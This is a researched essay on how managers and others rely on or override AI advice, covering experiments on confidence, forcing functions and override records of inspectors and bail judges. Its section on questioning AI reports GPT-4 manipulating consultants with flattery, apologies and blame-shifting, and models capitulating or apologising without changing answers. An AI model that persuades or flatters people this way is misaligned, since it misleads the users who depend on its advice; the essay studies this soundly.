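Following wrong advice was bound to lower accuracy, so the drop in "I don't know" answers is more informative. It shows that people may accept an available answer when they would otherwise have admitted doubt. A manager's epistemic authority includes deciding that the grounds are not yet good enough to act on. A chatbot that always gives a recommendation makes that decision less likely, whether or not its recommendations are good.

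These people mostly had no firm answer of their own, but a manager who does have one may find that the AI disagrees. In August 2026, the journal *Decision Support Systems* published an experiment on such disagreement by Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld of Ivey Business School in Canada. Salvador (2026) describes the method in *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions*. After a short conversation, 440 participants decided how much money to give another player, then predicted how much that player had given them and rated their confidence. They were then shown an estimate that they believed came from an AI, but the researchers had set it above or below each participant's own prediction. After seeing it, the participants predicted again.

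People were less confident after receiving the advice, and their confidence fell further if they rejected it. A director could therefore be right to override the AI and still end up less sure of herself. If this happened every week, she might stop overriding it, but the experiment covered a single occasion and can't show that.

The fall in confidence may also be partly regression to the mean. People who reject advice are often the ones who were most confident to begin with, and very high ratings tend to fall when people rate themselves again. The experiment had no control group without advice, so it is unclear how much of the fall was due to this.

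Soleimanof and Neufeld also found that when people's confidence matched their accuracy, 48% of those with low confidence moved towards the advice, compared with 14% of those with high confidence. When the two did not match, confidence made less difference. The rule of overriding an AI for "foundries I feel sure about", which looked poor earlier, would work better for a manager who is usually right when she feels sure. She could check this by writing down her confidence in each forecast and comparing it with what happened.

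*What's the Difference?* (2026) also measured how AI advice changed people's decisions and confidence, in this case when they were trying to identify an illness. When the AI contradicted their diagnosis, people kept their own in 176 cases and lost 0.36 points of confidence on average. They switched in 148 cases and were then 0.24 points more confident in the AI's diagnosis than they had been in their own. Agreement had a much stronger effect than disagreement. When the AI agreed with them, people became substantially more confident and took less time.

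An AI that usually agrees with a manager may make her much more confident without giving her any new evidence. If both rely on last year's delivery records, the AI's agreement is more like a repeat of her own opinion than a second opinion.

### When the recommendation is right and the reasons are wrong

These experiments all treat advice as a single answer that people either accept or reject. But a manager may agree with a recommendation and disagree with the reasons for it, or the reverse. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) separated the recommendation from the reasons.

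They recruited 121 people in the United States and Britain, who first filled in a questionnaire about their values. Each person then read eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisers. One dilemma might be whether to take a promotion or keep more time for the family. For someone who puts family first, the replies would be:

- Keep the family time, because being there for your children is how you care for them. (This adviser shares both the decision and the reason.)
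- Keep the family time, because saying no now leaves you free for a bigger offer later. (It shares only the decision.)
- Take the promotion, because the extra money is how you will care for your children. (It shares only the reason.)

The researchers prepared the replies in advance with help from models including GPT-5.5, so the experiment tested particular kinds of advice more than any model's ability to give advice.

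When people chose which adviser they would ask about a similar problem, they picked the one that shared their reasons but not their decision 40% of the time, the one that shared both 31% of the time, and the one that shared only their decision 29%. Park and colleagues suggest that people may like an adviser that starts from what they care about and then offers an alternative.

However, the questionnaire may have misjudged what people wanted to do. Someone who puts family first might want the promotion for the same reason the third adviser gives, in which case the adviser shares both their value and their decision. Park and colleagues recognise that one value can support different actions, and they used the questionnaire to construct the advisers, not to predict people's choices. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that people prefer to be contradicted.

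The preference disappeared, and no adviser was clearly ahead, when people considered the same advisers for new tasks, some of which affected other people, such as screening job applicants. People also refused all the advisers more often as the AI's role grew. They chose no adviser 12% of the time when it would only give advice, 27% when it would draft a message for them to review, and 38% when it would act for them. People with stronger values were more likely to refuse advice or drafts. The tasks were hypothetical, and nobody in the experiment had to follow the advice or live with the outcome.

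The distinction is still useful for managers because agreement on a decision can hide a disagreement that matters later. Suppose the AI recommends Foundry A because it is cheap, and the director approves because it delivers on time. Next year, a cheaper but less punctual foundry enters the market, and the AI recommends it instead. If the director has put the system in charge because it "always agreed" with her, she will get a supplier she would never have chosen. She could have foreseen this by comparing the AI's reasons with her own, but not from a record of how often they agreed.

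### Whether people and AI do better together

Results of individual experiments depend heavily on the task, so a summary of many is more reliable. The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It found that people and AI together usually performed worse than the better of the two alone. On average, the combination scored 0.23 standard deviations lower, a small but real loss, but 0.64 standard deviations higher than people working alone.

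The average combines very different results, depending on whether people or the AI did better alone. Where people were better, adding the AI improved on their results by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, adding people made the results 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's own. A plausible reason is that people who are good at a task can also tell when advice about it is bad, while people who are worse than the AI often override it when it is right. The combinations also did worse on decisions than on creative tasks, such as producing text or images, though few of the experiments tested the latter.

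This supports leaving people in charge where they are the better judges and using AI to help them. It gives less support to the common practice of having a person review the output of a system that is more accurate than they are, at least if accuracy on the task is all that matters. But the experiments usually gave people and AI the same information. Such a design leaves out private information like the director's knowledge about the metallurgist, which made her useful in the earlier calculations. The averages are therefore weak evidence about reviewers who know things the AI does not.

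Almost all these experiments also used systems older than GPT-4. As AI improves, it will outperform people on more tasks. If people keep overriding it as they did in these experiments, people and AI together will more often do worse than the better of the two would alone, and under-reliance on AI will increasingly be the cause.

### How accuracy changes what counts as over-reliance

Suppose a manager is right 70% of the time and makes errors independently of the AI. When they disagree, the manager cannot tell which of them is right and follows the AI 80% of the time. The table shows what would happen in 100 cases with AI systems of different accuracy.

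| AI's accuracy | Only the manager is right | She follows the AI's mistake | Only the AI is right | She overrides good advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 28.0 | 22.4 | 18.0 | 3.6 |
| 80% | 14.0 | 11.2 | 24.0 | 4.8 |
| 90% | 7.0 | 5.6 | 27.0 | 5.4 |
| 97% | 2.1 | 1.7 | 29.1 | 5.8 |

Her behaviour is the same in every row. With the weakest AI, she loses about six times as many good decisions to over-reliance as to under-reliance. With the 90% system, the two losses are almost equal, and with the best one, she loses more than three times as many to under-reliance as to over-reliance. A company that trained its managers in 2023 to be suspicious of AI might have been right then, but might now be losing money because of that training.

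The table also shows why two ways of measuring over-reliance can give very different impressions. In every row, the manager follows the AI 80% of the time when it is wrong and she is right, but the number of good decisions she loses this way falls from 22 to fewer than 2. An experiment that provides only wrong advice, like the one about "I don't know" answers, measures something like the 80%, so it can show that people are easy to mislead but not how often their AI will mislead them.

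The same applies to BCG's clothing company. For a consultant with GPT-4 in 2023, following the model on that problem was over-reliance. If a 2026 model finds the right brand, following it is sensible, and the 16% of consultants who would have been wrong alone are better off. Only a new test could show whether a particular model can be followed on a particular task. However, the problem the experiment revealed would remain, because some task just beyond the new model's abilities would still look no different from the rest.

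Some results should depend less on the technology. Dietvorst's participants reacted to a simple statistical model, and the AI in Soleimanof and Neufeld's experiment did not exist. These experiments test how people respond to a source they believe is an algorithm, and those responses may not change with every new model. But beliefs about AI also change, and a label that impressed executives in 2021 may mean something else to people who have since used chatbots every day and seen many of their mistakes.

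The difference in stakes between experiments and companies is harder to allow for. A director who overrides the AI and signs a contract with a bad foundry may face an audit, while a participant who lost a dollar by ignoring good advice did not have to explain it to anyone. That would make managers follow AI more than participants do. But managers also have much more reason to check a recommendation, because a bad one could leave them with three years of cracked pump housings, while a participant might lose only a raffle ticket. Experiments can't show which effect is stronger in a real company, because most give people a few minutes on an unfamiliar task and never ask them to defend their choice.

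## Experiments on questioning AI advice and keeping judgment active

In most of the experiments described so far, people could only accept or reject the advice. A manager who uses a chatbot can also question the advice. If the director doubts the case for Foundry A, she can ask where a figure came from, or point out that the sales forecast depends on the water utility. A good analyst will usually find a mistake when someone asks about it, but language models respond less predictably.

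### GPT-4 under questioning

Steven Randazzo, a visiting researcher at Harvard, and five colleagues studied consultants who tried to check GPT-4's work on BCG's clothing-company problem. Walsh reports in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* that the researchers logged 4,339 prompts from 72 consultants and classified the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies.

GPT-4's replies escalated in three steps. When a consultant first questioned the recommendation, GPT-4 repeated it with more supporting statistics. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* describes large volumes of data and analysis that nobody had requested. If the consultant pressed further, GPT-4 added apologies, flattery and assurances of effort and openness, but kept the same conclusion. After still more questions, it used a wider mix of arguments, and the conversation began to resemble a sales pitch.

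Randazzo and colleagues sort these tactics into Aristotle's three kinds of appeal. Appeals to credibility made GPT-4 look like a careful analyst, for example by showing its calculations or treating an error as minor. In one reply, it apologised for the confusion and added that "it seems you did not provide any financial data", which blamed the consultant. Appeals to logic used comparisons and precise-looking figures to support the original answer. Appeals to emotion included agreeing with the consultant ("You are correct in your assessment") and writing "we", as if the two were partners.

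Suppose the director objects that Foundry A is cheaper only if the water utility renews its contract. A chatbot that behaved like this would tell her she was right to raise the point and that "we" should test it. It would then show her a table of savings at sales of 22,000, 24,000 and 26,000 castings, all above the 20,000 at which A becomes cheaper, and recommend A again. Every figure in the table could be correct, but she would know nothing more about whether the utility will renew.

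The study does not show that persuasion caused wrong answers. Consultants with GPT-4 did worse on this problem than those without it, but they may have copied its first answer. The researchers also did not randomly assign people to push GPT-4 hard or gently. A consultant who got a satisfactory reply had no reason to go on, so the longest exchanges would tend to be the ones in which GPT-4 did not change its answer. It is also unclear how many consultants challenged GPT-4. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives the number as 244, but this may include consultants who had GPT-4 and never challenged it.

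Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education and technology, doubts that the business problem has a correct answer, and adds that a student might also defend a position against a professor. BCG's earlier experiment scored one brand as correct, but his objection still matters for most management decisions, where defending a recommendation may be reasonable. He also points out that GPT-4 dates from 2023.

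### How models respond to disagreement

Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, tested 14 models, ranging from five small ones to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model answered 210 questions in seven fields, including health, law and finance. A third of the questions asked for a fact, a third for an explanation and a third for advice. The researchers then challenged the answers, whether or not they were right, in six ways:

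- Factual correction: the claim is false.
- Evidence: the claim has no basis.
- Competence: the reasoning is poor.
- Established knowledge: the claim contradicts what the field accepts.
- Role: the model is not qualified to give this advice.
- Accountability: the advice could do harm.

Each challenge came in a mild, a medium and a strong version. Leaving out the kinds of challenge that didn't suit a given question resulted in 2,310 scenarios and 32,340 replies. Another language model labelled what happened to the claim in each reply, whom the reply treated as the authority, how it handled the disagreement socially and what support it offered.

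The models kept their original claim in 65% of replies, softened it in 18%, dropped it in 15% and replaced it with a different one in 1.5%. But 85% of the replies had an accommodating tone, offering agreement, praise or an apology. A third contained an explicit apology, and 59% of those kept the claim unchanged, so a manager who takes an apology as a sign that the model has changed its answer will be wrong more often than not. When told that its date for the fall of the Berlin Wall seemed wrong, one model answered "You are right!", gave the same date again and apologised for the error.

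Questioning the evidence for a piece of advice made models about 9 percentage points more likely to keep it than they were on average for advice, but only 12% of all replies named a source. When people challenged their advice, models also often referred them to someone else, in 33% of replies on finance, 49% on law and 57% on health. These referrals may be sensible, but a director who questions a penalty clause and is told to consult a lawyer still doesn't know whether the clause is sound.

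About 96% of the first answers to factual questions were right, and the challenges contained no new evidence, so keeping the claim was usually correct. The 65% therefore does not measure stubbornness. The advice had no answer key to check it against. Results also varied by model, with GPT-5.2 dropping its claim in 0.8% of replies and a small DeepSeek model in 40%.

### Models that give way to a user who is wrong

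A model fails in the opposite way when it drops a correct answer under pressure. Aamir (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, asked two very small models trivia questions and then disputed their answers in four scripted styles. The challenges led the models to change about 42% of their right answers to wrong ones but to correct only about 13% of their wrong answers.

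The effect of challenging an AI's answer depends heavily on what the user says. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, separated objecting to an answer from suggesting an alternative. In one test, 81 of a small model's answers were still wrong after it was first asked to answer again. Further requests corrected two of them, and starting a new chat corrected none. Stating the right answer corrected 75–95%, depending on the wording. But models also abandoned right answers when the user suggested a plausible wrong one. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) adds that models accept a challenge more often when it includes reasoning, even if the reasoning is incorrect.

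This may be partly why it was so hard to get GPT-4 to change its answers at BCG. Many of the consultants asked for clarification or justification, and such requests give a model no other answer to adopt. In *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (2026), where a simulated user disputed an invented earlier answer to a multiple-choice question, GPT-4 readily changed its answer. The same model can therefore be too slow or too quick to change its answer. GPT-5 was the only model in that test that mostly avoided both failures, though the test used just two questions.

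In *Conduct Under Pressure*, Parikh (2026) tested 60 models in conversations where a user kept pushing for four turns. In one, a shopkeeper wanted to hear that an unaffordable five-year lease would work out. Newer models gave way less often, and giving way had a correlation of about −0.65 with general capability. Models also gave way to people who offered no argument. When a nursing student about to drop out for an online shop asked the model to "just be happy for me", all nine OpenAI models released in 2026 ended up apologising for their warnings or endorsing the plan. Parikh notes that many readers would find an apology reasonable in that case.

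In all of Parikh's conversations, the model was supposed to hold its position, so the results don't show whether newer models have also become better at admitting their mistakes. They may also still give in to persistent pushback. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026), every model tested in autumn 2025 eventually conceded claims it had firmly rejected, or at least suspended judgment on them, although some newer models held out longer.

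### What a manager can learn from a challenge

Suppose a chatbot recommends the better foundry in 80 of 100 cases, and the director challenges it every time. Whether it always defends its recommendation or always gives way, 80 of the 100 original recommendations were right, which is what she would have expected without asking, so its response doesn't help her judge any particular foundry.

Challenging a model's recommendation is informative only if the model responds differently when it is wrong. Suppose 80 of 100 recommendations are good, and the model, when challenged, keeps 95% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. It will keep 82, of which 76 are good, and drop 18, of which 4 are good. A recommendation it keeps is now 93% likely to be right, up from 80%, and one it drops deserves a closer look.

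A model can also mislead. If the chatbot changed its answers at the rates Aamir found, the number of cases it got right would fall from 80 to about 49 after the challenges. A director who always names the foundry she prefers may also hear her own opinion repeated and count it as a second one. If she hadn't stated her preference, the chatbot might have caught her mistake.

She could test her own chatbot on twenty past decisions whose results she knows, including ten where its recommendation turned out badly, by challenging it on all twenty in the same words. That would take an afternoon. For a new decision, she could describe both foundries in a fresh conversation without revealing which one she or the chatbot had favoured.

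Walsh's article recommends checking facts outside the chat and using a second AI system to criticise the first. The BCG study did not test either measure. Outside evidence helped Tran's models mainly when it contained the right answer. Supplying a sentence with the answer corrected 67–76% of persistent errors. Sentences without it corrected few errors and, in the worst case, led a model to abandon 70% of its right answers. Pasting a loosely related report into the chat could therefore cause more errors than it corrects.

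### Deciding before seeing the advice

Other safeguards change what the manager does instead of relying on how the AI responds. These can look effective just because they make people distrust the AI. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment with advice from several AIs, therefore measures separately how often people keep a right answer when the AI is wrong and how often they switch to the AI's answer when it is right.

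Whether a safeguard helps a manager tell good advice from bad makes a large difference to her decisions. Suppose she is right 70% of the time and her AI is right 90% of the time. If she follows it in 80% of their disagreements, she makes 86 good decisions in 100. A safeguard that lowers this to 60%, whoever is right, leaves her with only 82, because she makes 1.4 fewer bad decisions from over-reliance but 5.4 more from under-reliance. If the safeguard instead makes her more selective, so that she follows 60% of the AI's mistakes and 85% of its good advice, she makes about 89.

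Much of the research on such safeguards builds on a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on "cognitive forcing functions", design features that interrupt quick acceptance of advice. Common examples make people wait for the advice, ask for it, or make their own decision before seeing it. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the features that reduced over-reliance most were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome.

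Two medical experiments on making a judgment before seeing AI advice reached different results. In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, doctors diagnosed patients with no AI advice, with advice from the start, or with advice only after an initial diagnosis. Those who diagnosed first were the most accurate and examined the clinical information more thoroughly. They were also better at telling right advice from wrong than those who had advice from the start. But in *Who Goes First?*, a 2022 study of 19 veterinary radiologists, those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They also found the advice less useful and, when they disagreed with it, were less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

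Deciding first can improve judgment or merely make people more attached to their own answer. In *Thinking Twice* (Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske, 2026), it made people use the AI more. The experiment gave 130 people two puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think of 10.

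People without AI got 33% of the puzzles right. Those who could consult ChatGPT from the start got 49%, and those who had a chance to answer alone first got 67%, up from 38% on their first attempt. The 41 people in the second group asked ChatGPT only 26 questions, so at least 15 of them never asked anything. The 39 people in the third group asked 52. Struggling with a puzzle may have shown them that they needed help. But ChatGPT's answers were always right in this experiment, so although it found less under-reliance, it didn't test over-reliance.

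Answering before seeing an AI's advice does not fully protect people from its influence. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made estimates from tissue samples alone and later with AI advice. Their final estimates moved towards the advice whether it improved them or made them worse, and the effect was stronger under time pressure. A director who records her own choice but has only two minutes before a meeting to reconsider it with the AI's recommendation may lose much of the benefit of choosing first.

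Confidence in the first answer also affects whether people accept AI advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) looked at 206 cases in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's. People switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time when they were least confident and 36% when they were most confident. The analysis covered only 27 people, and the researchers did not plan it in advance. If the pattern is general, deciding before seeing the AI's answer will harm managers who are often confident and wrong.

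The main drawback is that the manager has to do the work before knowing whether it was needed. Senior people may also dislike being contradicted. *The Devil's Advocate* argues that late AI advice invites comparison with the decision an expert has already made, and that this threatens senior experts most because their standing depends on their independent judgment. The advice might be easier to accept if the director saw it in private, before telling anyone her own choice.

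### Late advice and advice on request

Making people ask for advice gives them a chance to think first, but they may not ask when they should. At least 15 people never consulted ChatGPT about the puzzles, although one click would have given them the right answer. Showing the advice after a delay avoids that problem because everyone eventually gets it, but people have to wait even when they have nothing more to think about.

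Neither measure works everywhere. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 participants predicted whether psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing measures failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, and they did least for people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. A pause gives people a chance to reconsider, but someone who has no better way to assess the patient, or no wish to try, will probably give the same answer.

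In the experiments reported in *Timing of Algorithmic Advice*, a working paper from INSEAD, teams made better predictions when they received an algorithm's advice early rather than late, because they adopted it more readily. They also put less effort into understanding the problem together, and when the algorithm was poor, this combination made their predictions worse. A company that is sure of its forecasting model might therefore show it to the team at the start, but the team would lose some of the shared understanding it would need if the model failed.

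*It Depends on the Timing* also found that early help led to better decisions. In its experiment, a chatbot gave teams developing a new product information they needed, in either the first or the second half of the task. Facts and recommendations probably call for different timing. The pump company could give the director the foundries' delivery records and accounts on the first day, and hold back the ranking until she has made a provisional choice. She would then have what she needs to form her own view before the AI's ranking could influence it.

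### Explanations and stated uncertainty

Adding an explanation to AI advice, which many companies prefer to slowing people down, can make bad advice more convincing. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online participants made decisions about tutoring with AI suggestions, some of which were wrong. Written reasoning from the AI significantly increased over-reliance, while highlighting the relevant passages had no clear effect. Expertise offered only modest protection. Even without an explanation, the tutors' rate of over-reliance was 66%, compared with 76% for the online participants.

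*AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance on AI only when checking them was easier than doing the task. Suppose a chatbot recommends Foundry A over Foundry B to a director. If it justifies the choice by comparing their prices, she can check the break-even point in a minute, which could expose an error in either direction. If it says that A has "strong operational leadership", she would have to visit the foundry to check, which is most of the work she wanted to avoid, so the explanation mainly gives her a justification to repeat to the board.

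A statement of uncertainty is quicker to read, but it is useful only if the model expresses more uncertainty when its answer is more likely to be wrong. In Tran's experiments, one model's stated confidence fell as the conversation went on, even when its answers were getting better. So if the director sees a low figure after a long argument, it may reflect the length of the argument more than the state of the foundry.

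The AI can also decline to answer. When Tran gave the model that option, it declined in 94% of the cases where it had stayed wrong, but also in 62% of those where it had stayed right. A chatbot that is right 80% of the time and declined at these rates would answer only about 32 questions in 100 and be right on 96% of those. The director would run much less risk of over-relying on it, but she would lose about 50 correct recommendations and have to decide two-thirds of the questions herself. That could suit a company choosing a factory site, but not one that orders castings every day.

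### Hearing the other side

Doctors sometimes have to name an alternative diagnosis before they accept the obvious one. A similar requirement can help people judge AI advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* cites evidence that people over-relied on AI less when they had to consider why its suggestion might be wrong than when they received a standard explanation. However, people found such requirements tiresome.

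A manager can save work by having an AI argue against a recommendation. But if she tells a chatbot to make the case against Foundry A, it will make one however good A is, so the existence of an objection isn't evidence against A. Only the objection's content can help her judge A. "The forecast assumes that the water utility will renew" is useful because she can check it with a phone call. "Relying on one supplier carries risks" doesn't help her choose, since it is true of every foundry on the list.

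A well-written objection can also cause under-reliance by leading someone to reject a good recommendation. If the AI's recommendations are right nine times in ten, a critic that opposes all of them will be wrong nine times in ten. A fair test would have to count the good recommendations that people abandon as well as the bad ones they catch. Until a company has run such a test, it could limit the critic to naming facts that would change the recommendation if they turned out to be false.

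### Adjusting the output and justifying the decision

Letting people adjust an algorithm's forecast slightly addresses under-reliance. Dietvorst's participants were more willing to use an algorithm when they could do this, and the size of the change allowed made little difference, so some control was apparently enough. Allowing small changes takes almost no time, people like it, and a tight limit keeps them from making a good forecast much worse.

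The same limit makes it almost useless against over-reliance. If the water utility leaves, a director who may change the sales forecast by at most 200 castings can reduce an error of 8,000 only to 7,800. Her private information is most valuable when the forecast is badly wrong, which is when she needs permission to make a large change.

A company could allow large changes to AI recommendations but require a reason for them. The closest recent evidence on whether this makes people more careful comes from experiments that paid for accuracy. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, paying for accuracy made people more likely to override wrong advice. In one experiment, it also raised the share of "I don't know" answers among people given advice from 1% to 7%, but people with neither advice nor money at stake gave that answer 35% of the time.

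Since the advice was wrong, the experiments cannot show whether people with more at stake would also have rejected good advice. A bonus also differs from having to give reasons, because it rewards the director for being right even if she copied the AI, while having to give reasons affects her even when the outcome is good. Whether she follows the AI or overrides it, her reasons should be specific enough to check, such as "the chief metallurgist is leaving" or "A has delivered on time for two years". Writing two sentences per contract would take her a few minutes, and a year later someone could compare them with what the foundry did.

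## Records of what happens when people override algorithms

A year after the director overrides the AI and signs with Foundry B, she knows how B has performed but not how Foundry A would have, because A never made the castings. So nobody can simply go through a file of overrides and mark each one right or wrong.

### Why overrides are hard to score

Suppose the director follows the AI on 80 contracts, and 72 of the foundries (90%) deliver on time. She overrides it on another 20, and 16 of those foundries (80%) deliver on time. The company can't tell from these records whether her overrides helped, because they don't include how the AI's choices would have performed on those 20 contracts. Her lower rate makes the overrides look harmful, but she may tend to override the AI in difficult cases. If the foundries it recommended would have delivered on time in only 12 of the 20, she prevented four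 late deliveries.

Some decisions leave no outcome to check. A court learns whether a defendant will miss trial only if the judge releases him, and a bank learns whether a borrower will repay only if it lends. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Similar cases with known outcomes can mislead because, as *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points out, the decision-maker may have seen something that isn't in the data. Two foundries can look identical in the database even though the director rejected one because its metallurgist was leaving. The performance of the one she chose is then a poor guide to how the other would have done.

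Random assignment avoids this problem. If a company blocks a random half of its managers' overrides and lets the rest take effect, the two halves should otherwise be alike, so a large difference in results must come from the overrides. If a court assigns cases to judges at random, each judge sees much the same mix of defendants, so a very lenient judge's results show roughly what would have happened if stricter judges had released the people they detained.

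Researchers can also compare cases with and without a recommendation. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* uses a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright argues that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, much as in McLaughlin and Spiess's model. The comparison shows how strongly recommendations influence people, but not whether the judges would have been wrong to override them.

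### Restaurant inspectors

*Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024) studies health inspectors in a large American city who decide for themselves which restaurants to visit. The inspectors were supposed to visit every restaurant at least twice a year but reached only 40% of them, so their choices mattered a great deal. The detailed figures here come from an earlier draft of the paper.

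For eight weeks in early 2016, the city gave its inspectors a single list, in random order, of the top restaurants from three rankings and asked them to work down it. One ranking was the inspectors' own, of restaurants they intended to visit. Another came from a simple algorithm that ranked restaurants by their average number of past violations. The third came from a random forest (a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees) trained on past violations and data from the review site Yelp. The city told the inspectors that its data team had added restaurants likely to have violations, but did not mention algorithms, so a dislike of algorithms probably doesn't explain what they did.

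The city gives a restaurant 1 point for a minor violation, 2 for a critical one and 5 for one that risks causing food poisoning. Restaurants that only the inspectors had ranked highly averaged 6.8 points, compared with 11.7 for those picked only by the simple algorithm and 11.8 for those picked only by the sophisticated one. Including restaurants that both the inspectors and one of the algorithms picked raises the inspectors' average to 7.4, but the algorithms' picks still had over 50% more violations. The simple algorithm, an average that the city could have calculated from its own files, achieved nearly all the gain, although the study was too small to rule out a sizeable difference between the two algorithms.

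The inspectors gave up much of this gain. They visited 58% of the restaurants that only they had ranked highly, compared with 27% of those picked only by the sophisticated algorithm and 29% of those picked only by the simple one.

The inspectors visited 29 of the 108 restaurants picked only by the sophisticated algorithm, so nobody knows how clean the other 79 were. If those 79 would have averaged about 5 points, the algorithm's whole selection would have been no dirtier on average than the restaurants the inspectors visited from their own list. That would mean the inspectors were very good at avoiding clean restaurants on the algorithm's list but much worse at it on their own, which is possible but strange.

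The inspectors might also have had other goals. When the city asked why they had departed from the list, they most often said that it ignored distance. Yet an unvisited restaurant picked by an algorithm was often closer than the one they went to next. They also did not clearly favour restaurants that were overdue for a visit. Their own picks had last been inspected 181 days earlier on average, compared with 165 and 153 days for the algorithms' picks, but the difference could be due to chance. They did not find more of the most serious violations or choose more popular restaurants, where a problem would affect more people. The published version is slightly more favourable to the inspectors, concluding that they overrode the algorithms partly to pursue other goals but did not substantially improve on those goals overall.

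The inspectors may have had mistaken ideas about where violations occur. People involved in the pilot said that inspectors associated violations with older businesses, chains and seafood restaurants. The restaurants that only the inspectors ranked highly had been open for 7.3 years on average, compared with 1.7 and 3.2 years for the algorithms' picks. The draft describes this evidence as only suggestive.

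Kim and colleagues also interviewed 55 inspection departments (29 at the time of the draft), and all of them gave inspectors considerable freedom to choose. One manager explained that restaurants near a baseball stadium need more attention as the season approaches, and that software might overlook this. That would be a good reason to override a ranking. But if it is true every spring, someone could add it to the algorithm so that inspectors wouldn't have to remember it.

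### Bail judges

In American bail hearings, a judge decides whether a defendant goes home or stays in jail until trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 cases handled by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored the risk that each defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again, and recommended detention for the riskiest 16%. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

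A judge may override the algorithm because she disagrees about who is dangerous, or because she wants to release more people than its designers did. Only the first kind of override tests her skill at prediction, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, they compared the misconduct rate among those 80 with the rate among the 80 whom the algorithm scored as safest. A judge who ranked defendants exactly as the algorithm did would have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm, however strict or lenient she was.

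Some of the algorithm's 80 would be people the judge had detained, and nobody knows what they would have done if released. The assignment of cases helps here, because defendants within a given shift were assigned to judges more or less at random. Some judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the misconduct rate they saw was close to the rate for all low-scoring defendants. For other scores, Angelova and colleagues extended the trend across judges to the point where everyone would be released. The main result hardly changed when they extended the trend only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for the best and worst cases beyond that.

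An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and an estimated 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. The 69% estimate is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points, compared with 6 for the 90% estimate. On average, the overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. The 90% and 10% figures also appear in the version in the *Review of Economic Studies*.

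Angelova and colleagues could not confidently identify the good judges, even with an average of about 600 cases per judge. To study differences between judges, they labelled a judge "low-skill" if there was at least a 90% probability that the judge did worse than the algorithm, and everyone else "high-skill". The high-skill group therefore probably includes some judges who were no better than the algorithm, and does not exactly match the top 10%.

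The high-skill judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the other judges and were no more experienced. Neither political affiliation nor a law degree made a clear difference. Police work was the only background that did, with former officers 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group. Both groups used the information available to the algorithm in much the same way.

The high-skill and low-skill judges differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. To test this, Angelova and colleagues built models that predicted each group's decisions from the algorithm's inputs alone. The high-skill judges did better than the model of their decisions, so the other information they considered was helping them. The low-skill judges did worse than the model of theirs, which suggests that they would have made better decisions by applying their usual rules to the algorithm's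 inputs and ignoring everything else.

The files show that low-skill judges were less willing to release defendants who had no telephone number or lived in another state, though neither fact was a strong predictor of risk. They were more willing to release people with warning signs that court staff had noted, which did predict misconduct. Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, the high-skill ones put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, and less on race.

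Low-skill judges also overreacted to shocking cases. After a defendant awaiting trial was arrested for murder or another serious violent crime, low-skill judges' release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while high-skill judges did not change their behaviour. The extra detentions fell mainly on people with low risk scores and did not detectably reduce misconduct. A director might do the same after one foundry goes bankrupt, turning down others that have nothing in common with it and believing that she is responding to new information.

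*Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, treats the finding about better judges as suggestive because the study included only 62 judges. These judges also had little chance to learn anything the algorithm didn't know, because they usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted under five minutes. A director who has visited a foundry and talked to its staff has much more to add, so the share of managers who can improve on an algorithm might be higher than 10%. But more information also gives a manager more irrelevant details to react to.

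### Hiring, stock and prices

Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, which found that hiring managers who often overruled job-test scores ended up with worse hires overall. Comparing managers lets researchers assess overrides without knowing how rejected applicants would have performed. But the comparison is fair only if the managers had similar applicants. A manager in a town with few good candidates might overrule the test more often and also hire weaker people.

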